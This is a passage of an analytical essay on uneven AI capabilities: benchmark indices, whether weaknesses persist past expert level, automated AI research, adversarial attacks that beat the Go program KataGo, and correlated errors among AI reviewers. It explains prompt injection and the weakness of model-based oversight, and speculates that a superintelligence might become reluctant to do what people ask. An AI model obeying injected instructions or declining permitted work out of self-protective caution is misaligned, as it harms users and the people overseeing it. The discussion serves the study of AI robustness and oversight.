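The human data is also sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups. The technical scores listed for top performers come from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one champion at guessing locations from photographs. The lab's projection that models will reach the top-performer level by October 2027 depends on those two people's scores, and the lab advises caution about the date.

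Different baselines can also change the jaggedness index (J) considerably. The lab puts the human average on ARC-AGI-1 at 77 percent, while Morris and colleagues put it at 64.2 percent. With the lab's figure and the same standard deviation, Gemini 3 Pro falls just below the human average and its J rises from 0.91 to 1.19.

### What could replace the index

The simplest fix is the median absolute deviation, which Morris and colleagues mention as an alternative to clipping. It is the median of the scores' distances from their own median. For scores of 3, 4, 12 and 30 it is 4.5, so the unevenness is visible again. But it would still be 4.5 if the highest score were 300. Ignoring that increase is helpful if the 300 comes from a faulty test, but not if it comes from a real and dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks.

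Human standard deviations are an awkward unit for measuring superhuman abilities. If expert proofreaders catch 95 percent of errors on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, an AI that catches 99 percent is four standard deviations ahead. If the standard deviation were four points, the same AI would be only one ahead. An AI's profile could therefore look uneven just because human experts are more alike in some fields than in others.

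*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a little-known preprint, measures an AI's lead over a group of experts on a scale with no upper limit. The score is the average lead divided by a measure of statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of test tasks grows. This is a good way to establish that an AI is ahead but a poor measure of how far ahead it is, because the same average lead would score twice as high on 400 tasks as on 100.

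Another possible unit is rarity. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each level of difficulty correspond to the share of the world's population that would succeed. If success at each level is ten times rarer than at the one below, one person in 1,000 can do a level 3 task. This gives very different abilities a common unit, but the scale ends just before level 10, where fewer than one person in the world would be expected to succeed. The available data stops at a much lower level because it comes largely from school tests and short reasoning tests.

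The most promising replacement seems to be Zhou and colleagues' scales for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and attention. Written rules assign each question a level on every scale, and a model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. The result doesn't depend on how well people or other models do, and researchers can add questions at level 7 or 8 for stronger systems while leaving older models' scores almost unchanged. The scales also let researchers compare a model's ability with a task's demands, which is the comparison that matters most once every score is above the expert's.

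Ability levels would make a poor basis for a single index. Romero and colleagues estimated how much rarer human success becomes with each level, using language models to extrapolate from test-takers to the world population. The factor was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. Going up four levels would therefore make success roughly 700 times rarer for knowledge and a million times rarer for volume, so a model at the same level on both scales is not equally far above people. The levels are also measured at a 50 percent success rate, which is far too low for work where one failure could be disastrous. It would be safer to publish the level each ability reaches at a much stricter success rate, and to compare that whole profile with what the task requires.

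Even that comparison is hard in practice, because it requires knowing what the task demands. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. The survey measured the relative importance of each ability but not the level required, so the study's suitability scores can't be used to tell whether a system is capable enough for the work.

If harder questions are unavailable, evaluators may learn more from the ones that models already answer correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions and used its judgments to predict how the models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with the saturated scores alone. But the method failed to improve on those scores in four of the ten periods tested in mathematics and science. Judges calibrated on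 older models also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A TED-AI might differ from its predecessors at least as much as those reasoning models did from theirs.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts human performance as a useful reference point early in development but objects to anchoring benchmarks to it, and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This measure would suit the case of the engineer and her valve, since it would show how long the AI needs to learn what she knows. An AI could also adapt unevenly, learning a new programming language in a minute but taking a year to learn how a chemical plant behaves.

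Any score depends on somebody deciding whether the AI's answers are right. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes that when people can no longer check a whole answer, judges rule on specific objections to it, each small enough for a person to check. This would make more tests usable, but only for questions where a serious mistake can be stated as an objection that people can still follow.

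## Whether uneven capability will persist

Toner says that many people she talks to expect AI's uneven capability to disappear soon. She considers a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, the clearest example of this view. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A single line cannot show a system that performs like a professor in one subject and a preschooler in another. Toner thinks AI may keep getting better and still be bad at important things, although she accepts that it could eventually beat humans at most or all tasks.

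The writer Tomas Pueyo argues, as One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* summarizes it, that AI will end up better than any human even at the things it does relatively badly, because its abilities grow fast while the limit of human ability hardly moves. Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, doubts this. He thinks AI could become extremely smart without ever quite covering everything people do. Even if Pueyo is right that AI will overtake people at everything, its abilities could remain uneven. It could, for example, be slightly better than people at running a vending machine and far better at mathematics.

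### Why some abilities lag behind

Toner gives four reasons why AI improves faster at some tasks than at others, and Mollick adds a fifth. Some are much more likely than others to still apply once AI exceeds human experts in every domain.

Developers can train a model hardest on tasks whose results are easy to check. Business strategy is a bad fit for this kind of training, and so is Toner's example of planning a summer for two or three children. The parent has to fit together day camps and sleepaway camps, read reviews, and find out where the children's friends are going. Most parents manage it, but it's hard to write a program that scores the plan. Morris and colleagues suggest, as hypotheses to test, that training on checkable rewards may itself make models' abilities more uneven, and that more or different general training text may make them more even.

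Human graders fill part of this gap today. An experienced event planner can tell good plans from bad ones, and developers can train a model on her ratings. Once the model plans events better than she does, her ratings become less useful, and it might learn her mistakes from them. A program that checks proofs, however, works just as well no matter how good the mathematician is. The difference between checkable and hard-to-check tasks should therefore persist past expert level, and it could grow. TED-AI must surpass the best strategists, so developers will need to have found some way to train AI in strategy before TED-AI can exist. But a method that takes AI slightly past the best strategist may not take it much further.

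AI could still improve a great deal at mathematics. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton considers vastly superhuman mathematical AI a serious possibility within four to eight years, even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research. He imagines a system that can formally prove or disprove, in a couple of hours, anything a mathematician could have settled informally in about ten years. It is hard to see how anyone could train an AI to be that far ahead of human experts in business strategy, where the result of each plan takes years to arrive.

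The same problem can make AI uneven within mathematics. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* calls every AI-generated mathematical result so far "conceptually stale". That includes a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, even though it carried a $1 million prize and no human had managed it. Ruthenis sees these results as laborious constructions that combine known pieces in predictable ways, with nothing like "move 37", which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016. A computer can verify that a proof is correct but not that its main idea is illuminating, so we would expect training to lag in producing illuminating ideas. Ruthenis also considers the possibility that enough further training would produce new concepts. People will find it hard to agree on when that has happened, because no program can check whether a result is stale.

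Toner's next reason is that some work depends on facts that nobody can paste into a model. One of her colleagues at Georgetown spends much of her time managing the research center's finances. She has to use several awkward university websites, know which guidance documents are out of date, and know whom to call when something doesn't work. This doesn't take exceptional intellect, but the knowledge involved is much harder to give to an AI than a program's code, which is already text. Toner adds that a system built to handle Georgetown's finances probably wouldn't work anywhere else.

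Like the engineer's knowledge of her valve, this is something even a TED-AI would have to learn on site. It would have a big advantage over a new employee, because what one copy learned about Georgetown could be available to every other copy, and nobody would have to start again when a colleague left. This weakness should therefore last only until the AI has learned how the organization works, but it would return with each new organization.

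Sometimes the AI has the ability to do a task and lacks only access. One Useful Thing describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough syntheses of medical research. The work took two days, compared with about 12 work-years for people, and the AI was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data. These cases caused less than 1 percent of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved. A hospital could close a gap like this in an afternoon by giving the AI an email account, if it trusted the AI with one.

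In hostile settings, opponents look for the AI's weaknesses. Toner compares a group of scientists, all of whom want the AI to succeed, with a military whose enemies badly want it to fail. Attackers already hide instructions in web pages or emails that the AI will read, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a system mishandles one input in a million. The scientists may never encounter such an input. An attacker whose software tries 100,000 random inputs a day would find one in ten days on average, and a cleverer search would take less time.

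AI's vulnerability to attack could easily persist past expert level, because attackers will have better AI too. A system better than every human expert doesn't help the defender much if the attacker has one just as good and needs to find only one flaw. Defenders can run the same search on their own system first and repair what they find. Even so, AI that is safe to use among trusted people will probably remain unsafe around adversaries for some time.

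Toner's last reason is physical work, which the definition of TED-AI leaves out. She points out that some remote work also depends on physical experience. Her husband is a chemist who builds his own equipment. When he worked in Germany, a senior scientist with 40 or 50 years of experience could in theory have advised him over a video call, and that advice would count as remote work. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI giving equally good advice without ever having tinkered with anything. One of her readers, who taught an electronics lab over Zoom during the pandemic, found it almost impossible. But this means a human expert on a video call is also at a disadvantage, and so is easier for an AI to beat.

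Physical experiments would keep AI's achievements uneven even if its abilities were not. Toner notes that robots can already do some materials research by mixing powders or liquids and measuring their properties. A TED-AI could run thousands of these experiments while work in her husband's field was held up until someone built the next unusual part. Mollick points out that clinical trials take time because they need to recruit real patients, treat them and observe the results. Ten times as many good ideas for drugs won't produce ten times as many approved drugs if trials and regulatory review don't speed up.

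Mollick himself adds that LLMs don't permanently learn from their work. This reason can hardly apply to AI that exceeds experts, because Greenblatt's hiring test already assumes that AI can learn on the job. If developers solve the problem, the AI could also learn Georgetown's websites and some of the chemist's tricks, so one fix would close several gaps. Mollick warns that the problem may be harder to solve than researchers expect.

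Permanent learning may also not be the main thing missing. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists memory and continuous learning as candidates, along with judgment and insight, but leaves open what is missing. ChatGPT already has a form of memory. Developers can target a weakness like "can't do arithmetic" much more easily than one like "lacks insight".

### Automated repair

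People who expect the gaps to close usually expect AI to close them. An AI that could do AI research could find something current models do badly, write thousands of practice tasks, build a grader for them, and train the next model until the weakness was gone, then start on another. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without additional computing power. Forethought expects limited computing power to slow progress by restricting how many experiments can run at once, and expects training time to slow it too, since each new generation could take months to train. It finds plausible ways around both obstacles because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

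The AI that started this process could be very uneven. In the discussion of *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, one reader imagines a system that isn't very good at the work human researchers usually do but is extremely good at mass-producing training environments. That skill alone might set off very rapid progress, although the reader thinks it unlikely in the short term.

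Unevenness might also fade if AI could learn a new subject from as few examples as a talented person needs, because nobody would have to foresee its weaknesses and prepare practice tasks. It would learn mechanical engineering when somebody asked it to design a gearbox. Skills from other long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes early, would presumably help too. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last but concede that a sufficiently advanced AGI, or perhaps a superintelligence, might teach itself to eliminate any relative weakness.

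But an AI developer that could remove a weakness might have no reason to. A company with an automated laboratory would use its computing power where it expected the largest return, and so might a superintelligence. This would often mean improving weak abilities, because the first improvements to a neglected skill tend to take little computing power. It would not favor weak abilities that nobody pays for or that nobody has noticed. Weaknesses will also be harder to notice once AI beats every expert at everything, because no human will be doing the work better.

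Reed (2026) disputes the argument from automated research in the essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, but warns readers to expect "bombastic claims". The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people try to maximize it. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that an automated laboratory would mostly practice on its own tests. Its models could seem to approach superintelligence while only getting better at tests that don't carry over to the outside world. Reed argues that to become superhuman at other work, AI would need to do that work and collect data from it.

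Reed's argument is strong for tasks like strategy and weak for tasks like programming, where an automated laboratory could check actual results. For the summer camp problem, the laboratory would need an AI to grade the plans. If that AI judges plans as badly as it makes them, training on its judgments will preserve the mistakes. Judging is often easier than doing, though, so repeated rounds of training might still produce some improvement. AI companies also have millions of users, which gives their models far more practice in the real world than any person gets. However, the companies often never learn how a user's plan turned out.

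A more familiar objection is that automated research will be only as fast as its slowest part. If AI made 90 percent of the work instantaneous and did nothing for the other 10 percent, research would run at most ten times as fast. At 99 percent, the limit would be a hundred times. Researchers could partly avoid this limit by choosing projects that need less of the slow work, and even a tenfold speedup would shorten a three-year gap to less than four months. Such bottlenecks weaken the case for automated repair less than the lack of a good check does, because a laboratory with a bad grader would learn the wrong things, and speeding up its research would only make it learn them faster.

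Toner replies that the order in which AI gains its abilities matters even if they eventually even out. She shows a simulation of hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates. The temperature evens out in the end, but intense hot and cold spots remain until quite late in the process. AI's abilities could likewise go through a very uneven period before evening out. If AI learns to break into computer networks a year before it learns to secure them, people will spend that year exposed to AI attacks without AI that can secure their networks.

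### What happened to earlier gaps

Some gaps between human and AI ability have closed quickly, and others have lasted for decades. Morris and colleagues mention that GPT-3 could not do simple arithmetic reliably, but the same technology can now be used to prove research theorems. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that high-level reasoning takes computers little computation compared with perception. Nearly forty years later, visual perception still accounted for most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, although the best models now get nearly all its questions right on a single try.

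Mollick uses the idea of a "reverse salient" to explain why some gaps close suddenly. The term comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied how electrical systems developed and noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem. When engineers solved it, the whole system could jump forward. Mollick's example is slide presentations. AI models had been able to summarize a report for over a year, but they had to make the slides by writing code, and the dull results hid the models' other strengths. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw each slide as a single picture, including the words.

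The best-documented recent gaps come from the ARC-AGI tests, which ARC Prize designs to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few examples of colored grids changing according to a rule and has to apply that rule to a new grid. Leading models scored about 3.0 percent in May 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0 percent, according to OpenAI's own launch table.

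By then, ARC Prize had already released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts the model in a game without telling it the rules or the goal. When the test opened in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent, while people could solve all the games. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the supporting software that connects a model to the games.

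One reading is that gaps close fast once developers notice them. A test that was nearly impossible in March was more than half solved by September, and developers had a strong incentive to work on it because the scores are public. On this reading, a weakness in a TED-AI would be fixed soon after somebody published a test for it.

The other reading is that AI will always have some gap in its abilities. Each time models catch up, ARC Prize finds something else that people do easily and AI does not. Mollick similarly writes that every jump in AI ability has so far left new areas where humans are needed.

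The low opening scores are poor evidence for this second reading, because the designers look for tasks that models fail. They would get a low opening score whether AI had ten weaknesses left or ten thousand. The time and effort they need to find the next weakness would be better evidence, and there are signs that finding one is getting harder. ARC Prize moved from still puzzles to whole games, and *Humanity's First Exam* had to discard questions that its five models never got wrong. If this continues, designers will eventually be unable to write a test that is easy for people and hard for AI.

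Human-level scores on ARC-AGI would show that AI had caught up with people, but not that its abilities had become even. A test that people find easy can't show whether AI is, say, 20 years ahead of them in mathematics and six months ahead in mechanical engineering. The ARC-AGI results therefore support Pueyo's prediction fairly well but provide almost no evidence about unevenness above the human level.

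Benchmark gains may also exaggerate how fast AI is improving in general. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to have come from the software around the model, specifically from something close to the memory problem that Mollick describes. This is encouraging for people who expect quick repairs, because software is cheaper to change than a model. But optimizing a model for unfamiliar games may not make it any better at running an unfamiliar office.

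Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says that researchers mostly track progress on things that benchmarks can easily measure, and compares this to searching under a streetlight. It recommends giving up some rigor and tracking how much AI improves at real tasks that people do regularly at work. Epoch's staff have since done this, and the improvement they saw since an earlier trial is better evidence about hard-to-check work than any ARC-AGI score. It shows that gaps do close outside mathematics and puzzles. But Epoch's staff could still tell good work from bad, and they will not be able to do that for work beyond their own ability.

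### How far ahead the best abilities could be

Greenblatt's post pictures a TED-AI as roughly as smart as a top expert, with other advantages such as speed accounting for the rest of its lead. One reader thought this was too modest. The reader expected such a system to seem much smarter than top experts in more than half of all domains, because its other abilities would keep improving while the weakest one caught up. The reader also expected it to have surprising weaknesses in a few domains where advantages such as speed didn't help much.

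A simple model shows how large it could be:

Overshoot = pace × (T − t)

How far an ability exceeds expert level when the weakest ability reaches that level depends on how much earlier it got there and how much it has improved each year since. Suppose that programming reaches expert level first and mechanical engineering reaches it last, 3.5 years later. If both improve at the same steady pace, AI will be 3.5 years of progress ahead of the best human programmer when it matches the best mechanical engineer.

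OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, also 3.5 years apart. GPT-4 struggled with programming problems it hadn't seen in training, and GPT-6 Astra helped exhaust the hardest level of FrontierMath. On the assumptions above, the best human programmer would be about as far behind the new system as GPT-4 is behind GPT-6 Astra. Most of the system's other abilities would be between 0 and 3.5 years ahead of human experts. If they reached expert level at regular intervals over the 3.5 years, the average one would be 1.75 years ahead.

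The result depends heavily on the assumption of a steady pace. If AI research tripled its speed in the last of those years, programming would gain 2.5 years of progress before the change and three years' worth after it, for an overshoot of 5.5 years. If developers instead lost interest in programming once AI had beaten the experts, and progress slowed by half, the overshoot would be 1.75 years. Automated repair could also shrink the overshoot. If an automated laboratory fixed AI's weakness in mechanical engineering six months after AI had mastered programming, programming would be only 1.5 years of ordinary progress ahead, even if it had improved at triple speed throughout.

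Some abilities also have a ceiling. In tic-tac-toe, even a superintelligence can only draw against a careful child. Chess leaves far more room above human skill. Programs beat the human world champion in 1997 and kept improving, and the best are now about 900 rating points above the best human. By the standard rating formula, they would win more than 99 percent of the available points. Nobody knows how much expert work has a ceiling near human level and how much can be done far better than humans do it. An AI can improve little on a good human typist at transcribing a clear recording, but there is probably a great deal of room to improve on human experts at designing drugs.

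Progress could also slow near the expert level because models learn so much from people. Human text and ratings are much better for teaching AI what experts know than what no expert knows. An ability that depended on them might improve quickly up to expert level and slowly after that. If most abilities followed this pattern, they would cluster just above the level of the best humans, and Greenblatt's original picture would be about right. Programming and mathematics seem less likely to follow it, since a computer can check their results.

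The other advantages Greenblatt describes might narrow the spread as well. A thousand copies of an AI working in parallel might outperform a mechanical engineer even if one copy could not, which would make T come sooner. But the company could also use a thousand copies for programming. The reader also pointed out that it isn't obvious how these advantages could lift the AI past experts in its weak domains while leaving it seeming only as smart as a top expert in its strong ones.

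The model implies that someone who expects TED-AI to arrive late because a few skills will be slow to improve should also expect its strongest abilities to be further beyond human level when it arrives. If AI surpasses the best mathematicians in 2027 and the best mechanical engineers in 2047, it will have had 20 years to improve further at mathematics. On the much faster timeline that Lifland and colleagues consider plausible, it might have only a year or two, though each of those years could contain more progress. Only someone who expects AI progress to slow in nearly every domain can expect TED-AI to arrive late and exceed experts only modestly. A government that waited until AI surpassed experts in every domain before taking superhuman AI seriously could be acting decades after AI first surpassed them in some.

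## Errors that remain in systems better than any expert

An AI that is years ahead of the best mathematician will still make mistakes, if only because people will give it problems that no mathematician could solve. In the January 2025 essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, the blogger juggins argues that no level of intelligence would eliminate mistakes.

The argument starts from the claim that people and machines need attempts, failures and corrections to learn a skill. Someone who has read everything ever written about riding a bicycle can still fall off the first time. Juggins adds that there is always a task harder than the ones an AI has mastered, and that skill at familiar tasks carries over only partly to unfamiliar ones. An AI that keeps moving on to harder tasks will therefore keep failing at some of them.

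One reader thought the essay described well why many people expect AI to be less dangerous than others fear, but didn't share that confidence. Juggins replied that fallibility makes a superintelligence more dangerous, because a system competent enough to overpower people might also kill them by accident while trying out very advanced physics.

### Whether learning needs failure

The same reader objected that schools and books exist so people can learn from others' failures. The reader suspects existing records contain enough unused know-how for a very intelligent AI to do many things humans have never tried, without further experiments. Juggins accepts that knowledge reduces the number of failures, but thinks most of it came from people trying things and recording what happened, and no such records exist yet for anything radically new.

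The first Moon landing falls somewhere between these positions. Apollo 11 succeeded in 1969 although nobody had ever landed a crewed spacecraft on the Moon. Its crew had practised and failed in simulators, where they could crash without dying. The simulators were good because physicists had understood gravity and motion since Newton. An AI designing a new drug would have a harder time, because nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to replace a clinical trial.

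An extremely advanced superintelligence could still make mistakes even if it could simulate almost everything. A simulation can consist of millions of identical parts that all follow the same few rules, so the AI would need little data to fit it. It could use a simulation of atoms to build a model of molecules that needs less computation, and continue in the same way to cells, people and the whole world. But any error in the model of molecules carries over into the model of cells. As a crude illustration, if each of the four steps preserved 95 percent of what matters, only 81 percent would be left at the end. The AI would have to compare its results with the real world to find out what it had lost, and for a new technology, that means trying it.

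The one exception this reader allows is that simulating an even smarter superintelligence would amount to building it. The reader hopes the AI would take its time, since the universe may last a trillion years and a thousand-year delay would make almost no difference. A company with competitors is unlikely to agree, and a smarter successor is one of the first things an AI company would ask for.

The premise that harder tasks always exist is the part of the argument least open to doubt, but how much it matters depends on the consequences of failure. As one reader noted, Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and mistakes like this don't stop humans from dominating chimpanzees. Wiles was able to repair his proof about a year later. If a plan has a 5 percent chance of working and an AI can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent.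 But if 100 independent experiments each carry a 1 percent risk of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. The essay's argument is therefore most worrying for work where a single failure is permanent, such as releasing an engineered organism.

### The incompetence gap

An AI that attempted only what it could do well would rarely fail. The incompetence gap is the distance between what a system will attempt and what it can do reliably. A cautious surgeon keeps this gap small by referring difficult patients to a colleague. Juggins thinks a superintelligence that knew it could destroy itself by mistake might likewise become reluctant to do some of what people ask. But an AI that often declines work will lose customers to one that tries, so its developers will be under pressure to make it less cautious.

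Time horizons give a rough measure of the gap. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Somebody who gave the model four-hour tasks because it often finished them was giving it tasks about nine times longer than those it could finish 80 percent of the time. METR's margins of error were wide, and the ratio between the two horizons differs between models.

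A simple model shows what happens at stricter success rates. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work, then:

Horizon at success rate p = 50 percent horizon × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

This formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured horizon is much shorter, so the model failed at short tasks more often than a constant risk would imply. We might expect this from an uneven system that finds some short tasks hard.

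If a future AI had a 50 percent horizon of a working year, or 2,000 hours, the same formula would give it a horizon of 29 hours at 99 percent reliability and less than three hours at 99.9 percent. It might be better than every human expert, but people still couldn't trust it with more than a morning's work at a time if a failure would be disastrous. The formula underestimates the horizons of an AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes, as good experts routinely do.

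An AI's uneven abilities would be much less dangerous if it could warn people when it was likely to fail. To do this, it must be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they find out every day whether it rained. An AI working at the edge of its ability has few or no past attempts to calibrate against. The results may also take years to arrive, or no person may be able to grade the work.

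The knowledge needed to avoid a mistake is often also needed to notice it. An engineer who doesn't know that a certain steel turns brittle in the cold will design a dangerous ship and feel no less sure of it.

Good calibration on average can conceal overconfidence on new kinds of tasks. Suppose an AI reports 99 percent confidence on each of 10,000 tasks and gets 9,900 of them right, which is perfect calibration. If 100 of the tasks were of a new kind and the AI failed at 60 of those, it failed at only 40 of the other 9,900. Users would have good reason to trust its confidence based on the overall record, and they would have no warning that it fails at most of the new tasks.

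Fixing known failures could make people even more trusting. One reader of the essay expects humans, and later AIs, to keep removing the failures they can foresee until only unforeseeable ones are left. Everything might then seem to go well for a long time.

### Superhuman Go programs

The best-documented case of a blind spot in a system far above human level comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it learned whatever made KataGo lose. The second program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

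The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games. But a new attacker trained against the repaired program found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This worked even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat the best humans.

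The attacker is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. KataGo was badly calibrated in such games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

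KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's own type caused the weakness. The table shows how often attackers won against each version. A defender is stronger when it searches more positions per move.

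| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same practice, December 2023 | New trick with two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same practice, May 2024 | Ring, retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
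| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Training usually protected KataGo well against attacks it had already faced, but new attackers got past every defence, often with a small fraction of the computing power used for the defender. Tseng and colleagues still think that training against enough different attacks may fully protect a Go program. The obstacle is finding those attacks. In the nine-round experiment, finding them took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

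These results are evidence against the hope that simulation will eliminate mistakes. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator, in which KataGo could fail millions of times without harm. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it never learned to judge rings because it played only against itself, an opponent with the same weakness. The results also support juggins's view of generalization. Humans find the variants of the ring attack so similar that they can defend against all of them about equally easily, yet training KataGo against some variants left it vulnerable to others.

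In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the imperfections of superhuman game programs. It cites the earlier attacks, so it isn't new evidence about KataGo's latest versions.

Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and a general AI would have some protections that KataGo lacks. A language model learns from text by millions of people, which can include articles about the ring trick, while KataGo learns almost entirely from its own games. KataGo also can't learn from a defeat until its developers retrain it, whereas a TED-AI that learned on the job might fall for a trick only once.

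In other respects, Go should have been an easy case for defending against attacks. An attacker has only a few hundred legal moves, and KataGo practised against an opponent that was trying to beat it. A general AI could face an attack in any email it reads. The Go experiments show that a system can outplay every human and still make mistakes a beginner would avoid. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would make such mistakes without an attacker. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their experiments.

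### More work and more errors

Even when nobody is trying to make it fail, an AI that is more reliable than human experts could make more errors in total because it does more work. Suppose engineers check 1,000 bridge designs a year and mistakenly approve 10 dangerous ones, an error rate of 1 percent. An AI that checks a million designs a year with an error rate of 0.1 percent would approve 1,000 dangerous ones.

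This doesn't make the AI a bad choice, because the engineers would have made 10,000 mistakes on the same million designs. But the inspectors, courts and insurers who deal with dangerous bridges may be able to handle ten cases a year but not a thousand.

Additional reviewers could catch most of the mistakes if they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose three reviewers each check the same 1,000 dangerous designs a year and miss 5 percent of them. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same design only 0.0125 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), and about one dangerous design gets through every eight years. If they always miss the same designs, 50 get through every year.

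### Correlated errors

Mistakes that several systems or copies make on the same cases are called correlated errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured them in a test of how well models work out what a teammate has in mind. Three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 3.5 times. If the Claude figures applied to the three reviewers, between 0.6 and 2.3 dangerous bridges a year would get through. That is far fewer than 50, but up to 19 times the number expected if the reviewers' errors were independent.

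A large number of copies doesn't help much. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* uses a standard formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

Independent votes = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Adding copies of the same model to a vote helps little when their answers are highly correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model. Even at an average correlation of 0.53, three copies are equivalent to about one and a half independent votes, and a million copies to fewer than two. Similarly, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites psychological research in which averaging one person's repeated guesses helped less than averaging guesses from different people.

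Models from different companies also make overlapping errors, so using a mix of them is only a partial remedy. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard's data, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing at random among the three wrong options. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer, and likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

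The finding about accurate models is the most worrying for TED-AI, because it suggests that reviewers become less independent as they improve. Part of this effect may be harmless, since Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may agree on the closer ones. Two accountants who are both one cent off have made more similar mistakes than two who guessed at random, but their mistakes are also much smaller.

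Evidence on whether combining models from different developers helps is also inconsistent. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found practically no difference between pairs of models with the same origins, which agreed on 42.0 percent of their shared errors, and pairs with different origins, which agreed on 43.9 percent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, a mixed group avoided errors peculiar to one model but not errors caused by the difficulty of the case.

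Majority voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of them, but voting could not identify which one.

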